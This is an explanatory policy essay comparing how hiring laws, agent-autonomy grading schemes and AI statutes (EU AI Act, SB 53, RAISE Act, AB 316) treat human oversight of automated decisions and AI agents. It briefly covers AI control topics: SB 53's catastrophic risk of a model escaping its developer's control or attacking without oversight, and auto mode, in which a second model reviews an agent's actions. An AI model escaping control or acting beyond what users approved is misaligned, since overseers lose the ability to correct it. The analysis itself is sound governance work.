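The city could find out more than a student searching the web, but it has made little effort to do so. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same companies.

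The auditors also made test complaints to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are obeying the law.

All 32 companies had already published audits. The comptroller's comparison shows that the city missed defects at employers that had accepted some duty to publish, but it can't show how many employers without published audits should have had them.

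The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including software demonstrations where appropriate and better handling of complaints. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. A job applicant seldom knows how much weight a recruiter gave to a ranking, so an employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't apply still has little reason to expect a challenge.

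### California asks about replacement, Colorado about influence

California and Colorado both have rules on automated decisions that apply from 1 January 2027, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes their thresholds as "vastly different".

California's regulations cover technology that a business uses to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who only clicks "approve" doesn't count as involved.

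Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new version on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision", including decisions about job applicants. That is a much lower threshold than replacing the human decision-maker, because a score can influence someone who also considers other things.

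Businesses wanted Colorado to come closer to California. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected that the law would cover any output that was a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one. It warned of disruption to routine hiring and asked the state to exempt general-purpose AI tools where a person "retains full decision authority". That worry is reasonable, because a manager who glances at a chatbot's summary of a résumé could otherwise trigger the law. But the recruiter who opens no résumés also has full authority, because she could reject any ranking, and the exemption wouldn't require her to consider doing so.

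Colorado's attorney general first published two alternative tests of whether a person's judgment was independent, one easier for employers to pass than the other (Byte Back, 2026). The rules he adopted in November presume that a score or ranking materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process" (Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*).

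To rebut the presumption, an employer should show that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information besides the output, and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees an AI score. The law presumes that the score influenced the manager, but the employer can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. The employer can't rebut the presumption if the manager just hires the top name on the list.

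In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that an earlier draft of the presumption went beyond the statute. The presumption does burden careful employers, who have to document reviews they were already doing. But only the employer can produce this evidence, since a rejected applicant can't find out how long the recruiter spent on a résumé.

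The Chamber also objected to the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Such a promise doesn't bind later enforcement. Medical software makers face the same problem when they rely on the FDA's enforcement discretion.

For now, Colorado can't enforce the law. The AI company xAI has challenged it, and a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling, Staney reports. The rules were also not yet final in early December.

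### One recruiter under four definitions

The table shows how each definition applies to the recruiter who has approved every ranking for a year, assuming the law otherwise covers the employer.

| Law | Words that decide coverage | She opens no résumés | She reads all 200 and agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Probably covered | Probably not covered, although constant agreement might suggest that the ranking decides |
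| New York City | "substantially assist or replace" | Covered | Covered only if the ranking outweighs every other criterion or overrules her |
| California | "replace or substantially replace" | Covered | Not covered if she can interpret the ranking and change the decision |
| Colorado | "materially influence" | Covered | Presumed covered, unless the employer can show that her review was independent |

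A sign-off without real review therefore doesn't take the ranking outside any of these laws, at least as they are written. In practice, the laws differ when nobody has recorded how she works. In New York City, the employer can say that she weighs other criteria more heavily, and the city is unlikely to check. In Colorado, the employer would fail to rebut the presumption. Her record of agreeing with the software would also hurt the employer's case, because one kind of evidence the rules accept is a decision that departed from the software's output.

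Most recruiters probably fall between the two columns. Reading 200 résumés at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours, and the employer bought the software to avoid that work. Suppose a recruiter reads only the top 40 and chooses ten to interview. She has exercised real judgment about those 40 people, but the other 160 were rejected on the ranking alone. With them, she is in the same position as the manager who approved a supplier without seeing the other 199 offers. For those 160 applicants, all four definitions point towards coverage, even though the employer can truthfully say that a person chose everyone who got an interview.

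The laws also impose very different duties when they apply. Under the GDPR, the employer can't use the ranking this way unless one of the exceptions applies. New York City requires an audit and a notice but allows the employer to keep using a tool with poor results. In Colorado, a rejected applicant must receive, within 30 days, an explanation of the tool's role and can ask for a human review conducted without AI.

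Colorado's older privacy rules depend less on proving what the recruiter did. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* distinguish solely automated, human-reviewed and human-involved processing. But they require a written risk assessment for all three when profiling people creates certain foreseeable risks, so an employer can't avoid the assessment by adding a sign-off.

Employers can respond to the newer Colorado rules in ways that help applicants or only improve the employer's records. A company could tell recruiters to overrule the software once a month to create a record of disagreement. That would be classification gaming, and a good candidate might lose an interview because of it. Or the company could hide the ranking until the recruiter has read the résumés and recorded her own choices. If she doesn't reconsider those choices after seeing the ranking, the presumption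 shouldn't arise, because she didn't see the output before or during her decision. This design keeps the employer outside the law by removing the influence that the law is concerned with, but it also gives up most of the time the software was supposed to save.

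## How can an AI agent's autonomy be graded?

Laws on hiring software apply to one decision at a time, so a court can try to work out how much of that decision a person made. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon while its user approves all of them, some or none. Since 2025 researchers have proposed several ways to grade how independently an agent works. Some borrow from the SAE levels of driving automation, so a regulator that adopted one of these could face the same problems those levels have caused.

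### What the user does

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

1. **Operator (L1).** The user plans the work and calls on the agent for help, such as summarising a report.
2. **Collaborator (L2).** The user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks.
3. **Consultant (L3).** The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can request changes but may not be able to take over.
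4. **Approver (L4).** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs approval for a consequential action.
5. **Observer (L5).** The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and shut it off.

They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. Autonomy differs from capability, because a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. It also differs from what they call agency, which depends largely on the agent's tools. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

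On this view, autonomy is a design decision, so it doesn't have to rise as models improve. That helps regulators, who can require a developer to make a different decision. But the grade then starts from design intent, as an SAE level does.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE scale more directly. Its levels run from A.0, where the system does only what its user dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. At A.2, the user must be ready to take control at any time, like the driver of a Level 2 car. At A.3, the agent does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions, and at A.4 it needs no help in certain circumstances.

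The numbers on the two scales don't match. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats the definition of A.3 as equivalent to L2. A law that applied to agents at "level 3 and above" would therefore cover different products depending on which scale it used.

### What the agent can do and what it may do

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AI agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They give AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, the same autonomy rating, A.3, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools. But they rate AlphaGo's efficacy at only E.1, because its worst mistake loses a game, and Claude's at E.3.

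An efficacy rating combines how much control an agent has with the kind of environment it works in. The environment can be simulated, mediated (people have to carry out or act on the agent's output) or physical. An agent with moderate control is rated E.2 in a simulated environment, E.3 in a mediated one and E.4 in a physical one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer these ratings as rough guides and want industry, safety researchers and governance bodies to develop better measurements together.

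Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a method for grading agents inside a company, in their case ExxonMobil. They compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability from C1 to C5, which sets an upper limit on its permission level, from A1 to A5. They then use the company's risk questionnaires to decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they lower the permission level by one, and if even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the application.

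At A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, and each action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or have another safeguard against harm. At A4 people set the goals and limits but no longer supervise the steps.

ExxonMobil has an agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The reviewers rated its capability C4 but permitted only A3 autonomy, because a bad repair can corrupt downstream data. A second system, which helps engineers with oil wells, has C3 capability but may only advise, because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

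Reversibility matters a great deal in this method, and it doesn't depend on who approved the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which has separate five-level scales for autonomy and agency, makes the same point. If a user approves the deletion of a database that has no backup, the data is just as lost as if the agent had deleted it unasked.

### Evidence from code and from use

A regulator might prefer evidence that doesn't rely on the developer's description. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) assesses an agent by reading the code that runs it, without running the agent. The researchers tried this on ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers scored each application as low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions it can take, its environment, how its parts interact, how often it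 consults a person, and how easily people can monitor it.

Some of this is easy to check. For example, one AutoGen setting determines whether an agent consults a person always, only about when to stop, or never. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score on this attribute. But "always" can be misleading, because a developer can also set an automatic reply that lets the agent continue after a delay if the person doesn't respond. That puts the agent at level 6 rather than level 5 on the old undersea scale.

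The researchers' agreement was 0.64 overall, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was only 0.30 for the actions an agent can take, partly because developers add their own tools. That is too low for a legal test, since a firm could reasonably expect a second inspector to reach a different answer. The method also requires access to the code, which makers of closed products would have to provide.

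Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how an agent and its user interact. Cihon and colleagues accept this limit and suggest using code inspection alongside tests of running agents.

One way Anthropic has measured autonomy is to check usage records for how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The measure is imperfect because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

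Anthropic also had Claude rate nearly a million actions by its customers' agents from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Sending meeting reminders automatically averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records for users averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. If duties depended on autonomy alone, sending reminders would carry heavier duties than retrieving medical records. The ratings are Claude's own, and Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review an action later, so the ratings are better for comparing kinds of action than for setting a legal threshold.

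### One coding agent in four settings

Suppose a programmer uses a coding agent to merge duplicate entries in a company's customer database. The agent could work in any of four settings:

- It asks before each command and works on the live database.
- It asks only before deletions and works on the live database.
- It runs freely in a test environment, on a sealed copy filled with invented customers.
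- It runs freely on the live database.

In the last two settings, the programmer has only a log and a stop button. The agent is the same in all four settings, and Zheng and colleagues would probably rate its capability C4, the level they give to advanced coding agents. None of the four papers grades this example, so the table applies their definitions to it. For Cihon and colleagues, the table shows two of the five attributes, and "high" means more autonomy.

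| Setting | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Cihon and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues (permission needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before each command | L1 or L4 | A.2, E.3 | Consulting a person: low. Environment: high | A3 |
| Asks only before deletions | L4 | A.3, E.3 or E.4 | Consulting a person: middle. Environment: high | A4, or A3 if everything except deletion is reversible |
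| Runs freely in the test environment | L5 | A.4, E.2 | Consulting a person: high. Environment: low | A3, if someone watches the log |
| Runs freely on live systems | L5 | A.5, E.3 or E.4 | Consulting a person: high. Environment: high | A4 |

The schemes differ most in how they grade the agent in the test environment. Feng and colleagues' levels place it at the top, alongside the agent that runs freely on real customers' records. Zheng and colleagues' method groups it with the agent that asks before every command, because the programmer can reset the test copy after a mistake. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings give it nearly the highest autonomy of the four settings but the lowest efficacy.

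Zheng and colleagues' answer is the most useful for a regulator, provided the copy really is sealed. AutoGen's standard container keeps an agent from changing the computer it runs on but leaves it connected to the internet by default, so the agent could still send data out.

Feng and colleagues can fairly reply that they never meant the level to measure risk on its own. They treat the environment separately and accept that developers may be justified in building L5 agents for closed environments. But a legislator who copied only the five levels would put the same duties on an experiment with invented customers as on unsupervised changes affecting real ones.

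The first row has a different problem, because one number has to cover both who plans and who gives permission. The agent runs nothing without approval, which fits L1. But L1 also assumes the user plans, and here the agent plans everything while the user clicks "approve", which seems closer to L4. The undersea scale had the same fault, which is why Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split it into four functions.

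Using several ratings avoids some of this, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy rating still doesn't fit the live database well. An agent can overwrite a customer's address without a human intermediary, so the environment isn't really mediated. It isn't physical either, since a database record isn't tangible. Much of what agents do, including making payments and sending emails, fits neither category well.

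The second setting is hard to grade because the agent's independence varies by command. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that can limit an agent's independence in a particular action, separately from whether it may take part in that action. Under this scheme, deletions would be at level A2, where the agent needs a person's approval, and the other commands at level A3, where it acts alone within set limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends choosing the level of autonomy for each class of task.

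That describes the agent more accurately, but someone has to sort the commands. An agent that asks for approval only before deletions could replace every customer's address with a blank without asking, because that is not technically a deletion.

A fifth scheme, from Liu and colleagues, avoids these distinctions by taking the worst score. It combines Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels with twelve risk ratings, including reversibility and data sensitivity. An agent is in the top tier if any rating is "high" or if its autonomy level is L5. The agent would probably be in the top tier in all four settings. In three of them, this is because it can reach regulated customer data. In the test environment, it is only because nobody has to approve anything.

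Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that several low risks shouldn't cancel out a serious one. That is sensible for a company deciding which agents to examine first. But if legal duties were based on it, the programmer would have no reason to prefer the sealed copy, because the agent would be in the top tier either way.

### Who assigns the grade

Carmakers assign their own SAE levels, and the checks on those levels work best against makers that overstate their cars' automation. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which would work against developers that understate an agent's autonomy. An outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit organisation or a company, would certify the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, tools and environment.

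To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests. If the agent acted more independently than the developer had claimed, the certifier would refuse the certificate and ask for a revised agent or case. This is better than assigning a level based on how the developer intended the agent to behave, though a company that sells certificates might be reluctant to fail its customers.

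The certifier would also need a good test, and the one Feng and colleagues sketch has a flaw. In their "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a required score, a person gives it a little help, then more each round until it reaches the score. The amount of help it needs determines its level, so an agent that reaches the score alone is L5.

This test works for an agent that stops and waits for an answer, because it can't finish alone. But suppose a developer sells a clumsy agent that runs without supervision. If it passes the tasks only when a person advises it throughout, the test might grade it L3, although its customers run it at L5. A more competent agent sold the same way would get L5. The test measures how much help the agent needs, which is closer to capability than to the design decision that Feng and colleagues wanted to separate from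 it. A certifier could correct for this by also recording what the agent does when nobody answers its questions.

Zheng and colleagues leave both grades to the organisation that uses the agent. ExxonMobil has good reason to be careful with its drilling data, because it would suffer much of the harm from a mistake. A company whose agent's mistakes would mainly harm outsiders has less reason to grade it strictly. Honest reviewers could also disagree about a grade. For example, Zheng and colleagues describe the data repairs as reversible but warn that a bad one could introduce unnoticed errors.

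Liu and colleagues, whose method is also a self-assessment, acknowledge that different people may give different scores. Their own examples show how easily this can happen. Under their rules, an agent with full authority to execute transactions scores "high" for the actions it may take, yet their sample purchasing and payments agent scores "low" on that rating. A "high" would have moved it from the middle tier to the top one.

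Outsiders can grade agents without the developers' help, but they have limited evidence to work from. Staufer and colleagues assigned Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels to 30 products using public documents and demonstrations, without testing how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

Many of the products also covered several levels. ChatGPT Agent ranged from L2 to L4. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, was at L1 to L3 while a customer set up an agent and at L5 once that agent ran automatically. HubSpot could truthfully call Breeze collaborative by describing only the set-up stage.

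### Settings and updates

An AI agent's user can often raise its level of autonomy, whereas a driver usually can't turn a Level 2 car into a Level 4 one. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for Claude Code, a user can change how often the agent asks for approval by pressing two keys during a session. Some approval requests include an option to say yes and switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. Another mode, called "accept edits", also lets the agent delete files in the project folder without asking.

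Software updates can also change the setting. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans, as Willison reported, and later versions extended that default to every plan. Users who had never chosen a mode went from approving most actions to approving few, while those who had chosen another mode in their settings kept it.

Auto mode is hard to grade on scales based on the user's role. Feng and colleagues count another AI as the "user" only if it made the original request, which the reviewing model didn't. On their scale, the update therefore moved many sessions towards L4 or L5. Cihon and colleagues' method would also record less consultation with a person. Zheng and colleagues might leave the agent at A3, because the automatic review could count as a protection against harm.

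In Anthropic's own test, the reviewing model caught far more dangerous commands than people did. If that holds in ordinary use, the update made the agent safer while raising its autonomy grade. A law that attached heavier duties to a higher grade would then discourage companies from replacing a weak human check with a stronger automatic one.

Feng and colleagues propose that a change to an agent's model, tools or environment can invalidate its certificate, which the developer then has to renew. Minor updates could go through a faster review. The renewal requirement would cover an update like Anthropic's if the certifier treated the default mode as part of the agent's specifications. Renewal would be slow for a product that changes every few days, and the certifier would have to decide which updates were minor.

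A user's choice of setting is easier to deal with, because the certificate sets a maximum level of autonomy. If any user can turn off the requests for approval, that maximum is L5, however cautiously most people use the agent. To get a lower certificate, the developer would have to remove the option or let someone else lock it. Anthropic already lets a company's administrators disable auto mode for their staff. But a programmer working alone is also the administrator and could undo the lock unless the developer controlled it.

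Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue for reassessing agents regularly in each setting where people use them. They note that a new tool or more memory can change an agent's ratings even if the underlying model stays the same, and they ask at what point it becomes a different agent. Zheng and colleagues' method makes reassessment easier inside one company, because reviewers can lower an agent's permission from A3 to A2 without rating its capability again.

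Anthropic argues that tests before release cannot fully establish an agent's autonomy, because it depends on the model, the user and the product. From its usage records, Anthropic could see when a programmer turned off approval requests, but not directly whether she had approved other requests without reading them. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open question for L4 agents. They also point out that an L4 agent that needs only a simple approval to complete a dangerous task poses a similar risk to an L5 agent.

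## What do present rules for AI agents make duties depend on?

The main laws that apply to AI agents in late 2026 assign heavy duties according to what a system is for, how much computing power went into its model, how much its developer earns, or whether someone suffers harm, not according to a grade of autonomy. A programmer who turns off her agent's approval requests changes its grade on most of the researchers' scales, but usually doesn't change her legal duties or the developer's.

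| Rule | What its duties depend on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's intended purpose | Binding, but not applicable until December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's generality and, for the heaviest duties, its risk, which the Act presumes from computing power | Binding |
| EU AI Act, notice to users | Whether the system interacts with people | Binding |
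| California's SB 53 | Computing power used in training, and revenue | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Computing power used in training, and revenue | Binding from January 2027 |
| California's AB 316 | Whether someone sues over harm | Binding |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | The risks of a particular use, including autonomy | Voluntary |
| US standards work at NIST | No duties | Voluntary |

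### Purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's definition of an AI system requires that it be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". This requirement only helps determine whether the Act applies. Both an agent that asks before every command and one that runs all night without asking meet the definition.

The heavy duties apply to high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. Others have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage the system's risks, document it and design it so that people can oversee it.

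The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system's purpose is on the list of high-risk uses, so a provider can't make its system low-risk just by requiring a person to approve the output. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, real human review can take a decision outside the rule.

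Classifying systems by purpose can produce results that look odd. An unsupervised coding agent that merges duplicate customer records on a live database probably isn't high-risk, because that isn't a listed purpose. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every résumé. This approach makes sense for protecting people from unfair decisions about jobs and loans, since a supervised decision can also be unfair. It works less well for preventing accidents such as a deleted database, where the danger depends on what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo its mistakes.

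### An agent that "prepares" a decision

The Act's nearest equivalent to an assistive category is Article 6(3), which exempts some systems with a listed purpose. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions. In slightly simpler words, the provider must intend it to:

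1. perform a narrow procedural task;
2. improve the result of work a person has already completed;
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
4. perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission reads "preparatory" in the fourth condition narrowly, so an agent that gathers material for a recruiter may not meet it. Software that gives an official the legal provisions that apply to benefit claims is preparatory, because that information isn't about any particular claimant. It stops being preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a claimant's case.

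The exemption also doesn't cover systems that profile people, that is, automatically process personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their reliability or performance at work. Predicting who would be a good employee is profiling, but sorting people by age or height may not be.

Consider the employer with 200 applications again. The draft's reasoning would probably classify an agent as follows:

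| What the agent does before the recruiter chooses | Probable classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Converts résumés to one format and marks exact duplicates | Exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| Finds the employment law and company policy that apply | Exempt | It provides general information |
| Labels parts of each résumé "useful" or "less useful" | High-risk | It judges the material the recruiter will assess |
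| Ranks the applicants or recommends ten for interview | High-risk | It evaluates and profiles them |
| Converts the résumés, then sends them to a second agent that ranks them | High-risk | The two agents together influence the decision |

The recruiter makes the final choice in every row, so the provider could truthfully say that each agent only helps her.

Summaries are harder to classify. An agent that reduces each résumé to a fixed list of employers, dates and qualifications is mostly changing the format, so the provider has a reasonable case for exempting it. That case is much weaker if the agent chooses what to include, because it might leave out the charity that an applicant ran for ten years, and a recruiter who reads only the summary wouldn't know.

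A provider could try to game the classification by splitting a ranking system into several modules and claiming that each does something harmless. Under the draft, the European Commission would assess the modules together, as the last row of the table shows. It would do the same for agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

The draft is less clear about ordinary tools that an agent uses. One passage leaves procedural tools eligible for the exemption if they are genuinely separable from the high-risk system. Another, read literally, would deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system, whatever the system's purpose. The first approach is fairer to the maker of a document converter, who may not know which agents will use it. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue for more oversight of the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates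 agents and their tools. The maker of that software is better placed to know what the combined system does.

### Who decides that the exemption applies

The provider classifies its own system, much as a carmaker assigns its own SAE level. But it must document its assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk rules.

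The EU weakened the registration requirement in July 2026, when it adopted the AI part of its digital omnibus. Under the original Act, which Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces, a provider had to register a short summary of why its system wasn't high-risk and list the countries where it was available. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* marks both items as deleted. The provider must still register the system's purpose and the condition it relies on. An entry could therefore identify a recruiting tool and cite the "preparatory task" condition without explaining why it applies.

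The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus, justifies this as reducing costs while keeping the full assessment available to authorities. That is reasonable if authorities often ask for it. These rules give a rejected applicant or a journalist no right to request it. They can still learn more from the database about software that a company considers exempt than they can under New York City's hiring law.

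A provider can avoid even this registration if its product's purpose isn't on the list. That matters most for general-purpose agents, which can both sort job applications and book flights. According to the draft, if a provider presents such a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's advertising shows the agent choosing job candidates.

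Providers have a good objection to part of the European Commission's approach. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and it treats foreseeable misuse separately. A company that says nothing about recruitment hasn't clearly specified it as a purpose. But the Commission also has a good reason for its approach, because otherwise the provider of a general-purpose agent could avoid the high-risk duties by staying silent about how customers use the agent.

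The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

An employer can also become a provider by giving an ordinary agent a high-risk purpose, such as turning an office assistant into software that ranks job applicants. The employer then takes on the provider's duties for that system. The original provider must help by sharing technical documents and known failures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the employer could have duties it lacks the information to meet.

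### What the omnibus delayed

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus, which took effect six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. So as of December 2026, no provider of an AI agent has to meet these duties yet.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company could launch a recruiting agent in November 2027 to get this exemption. Developers update agents often, so the exemption might not last long, depending on which updates count as significant. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

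The omnibus also changed which AI counts as a safety component of a product. AI used only for non-safety aspects of "user assistance", "automation" or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The rule therefore treats assistance and automation the same way. For example, software that predicts which floor will need a lift next might only make the lift more convenient. Software that decides when the doors may open would be a safety component, even if its maker called it an assistant, because its failure could kill someone.

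### Autonomy and human oversight

Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight measures commensurate with its risks, "level of autonomy and context of use". An agent that rejects applicants by itself would probably need stronger measures than software that suggests a ranking, even though both are high-risk.

The Act allows different kinds of oversight. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it where appropriate, but doesn't have to approve every action. The provider must also enable that person to remain aware of automation bias.

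Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since wrong advice lowered the scores of even the doctors trained in AI in the Pakistani trial. A provider could describe the bias in its manual and offer a stop button without showing that ordinary users notice mistakes in time. Article 14 is better read as requiring evidence that they do, because the Act requires that people can oversee the system "effectively".

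### European duties that already apply

Some parts of the AI Act already affect agents. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in April that the Act covers them "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). Most agents run on general-purpose models, whose providers have duties of their own. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

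The heaviest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 calculations. The number of approvals an agent requests doesn't affect whether its model meets this threshold. The duties fall on the model's provider, which may not be the company that built the agent.

Under the omnibus, company structure also affects who supervises an agent. The AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same company, or companies in the same group, provide both the agent and its model. If a start-up builds a nearly identical agent on another company's model, a national authority usually supervises it.

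Providers of agents that interact with people must also design them to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent technology, notes that the rule doesn't cover an agent that communicates only with other machines. A chatbot that gives a shop's opening hours may therefore need a notice, while an agent that changes a customer database without interacting with people may not.

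The European Commission has called its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage". The omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies used to describe which systems an outside assessment body is qualified to check, but this doesn't create any duties for agents.

### Model size and company revenue

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The heaviest duties apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

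New York's RAISE Act also combines training size with the $500 million revenue threshold. From January 2027, large developers in New York must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

SB 53 includes autonomous behaviour among the harms it is meant to prevent, although neither threshold depends on autonomy. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A large developer must plan for such behaviour even if it sells the model only as a chatbot.

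Regulators can apply these thresholds by checking a company's revenue and training records, without knowing how millions of people use its agents, and a user can't change either figure in a settings menu. The thresholds also spare small companies duties they might struggle to afford.

But the thresholds leave out many companies that use agents. Suppose a start-up uses another company's model to run an agent that pays suppliers without supervision. The model's developer may have duties under SB 53, but the start-up doesn't, even though it gave the agent access to the bank account. The thresholds could also become outdated if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power. SB 53 is a reasonable response to catastrophic risks from the largest developers' models, but it does little about smaller harms such as a mistaken payment.

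### When an agent causes harm

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies after an accident and covers AI at any level of autonomy. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Public.law's copy of the statute, *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

Under AB 316, a company that lets an agent act alone cannot defend itself in court by claiming that nobody was responsible for what the agent did. The bill's supporters included the state's federation of labour unions, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316*.

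The law doesn't make a company liable for everything its AI does, since a defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. These defenses address much of the worry that a developer would have to pay for every strange use of its product. An injured person must also prove the rest of their case.

The user's settings could therefore matter a great deal in court, because the developer can blame the user for choosing autonomy even though it can't blame the agent's autonomy itself. Suppose an agent destroys $100,000 worth of a user's records and the user sues the developer for negligence. If the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the user for turning off approval requests, the user would recover $40,000.

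Calling a system assistive still helps a defendant for the same reason. In California, AB 316 wouldn't stop a carmaker from blaming an inattentive driver, as Tesla did with partial success in *Benavides*.

### Voluntary rules in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is closer to the researchers' grading schemes than any of these laws is. It advises organisations to consider an agent's autonomy along with its access to sensitive data and outside systems, the actions it can take, and whether anyone can reverse them. It also recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and warns about automation bias.

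Like Zheng and colleagues' method, this approach would favour the coding agent on the sealed test database. A user could also reduce the risk by limiting what the agent can change, without approving every command. The framework is voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal, but existing laws still apply to what an organisation's agents do.

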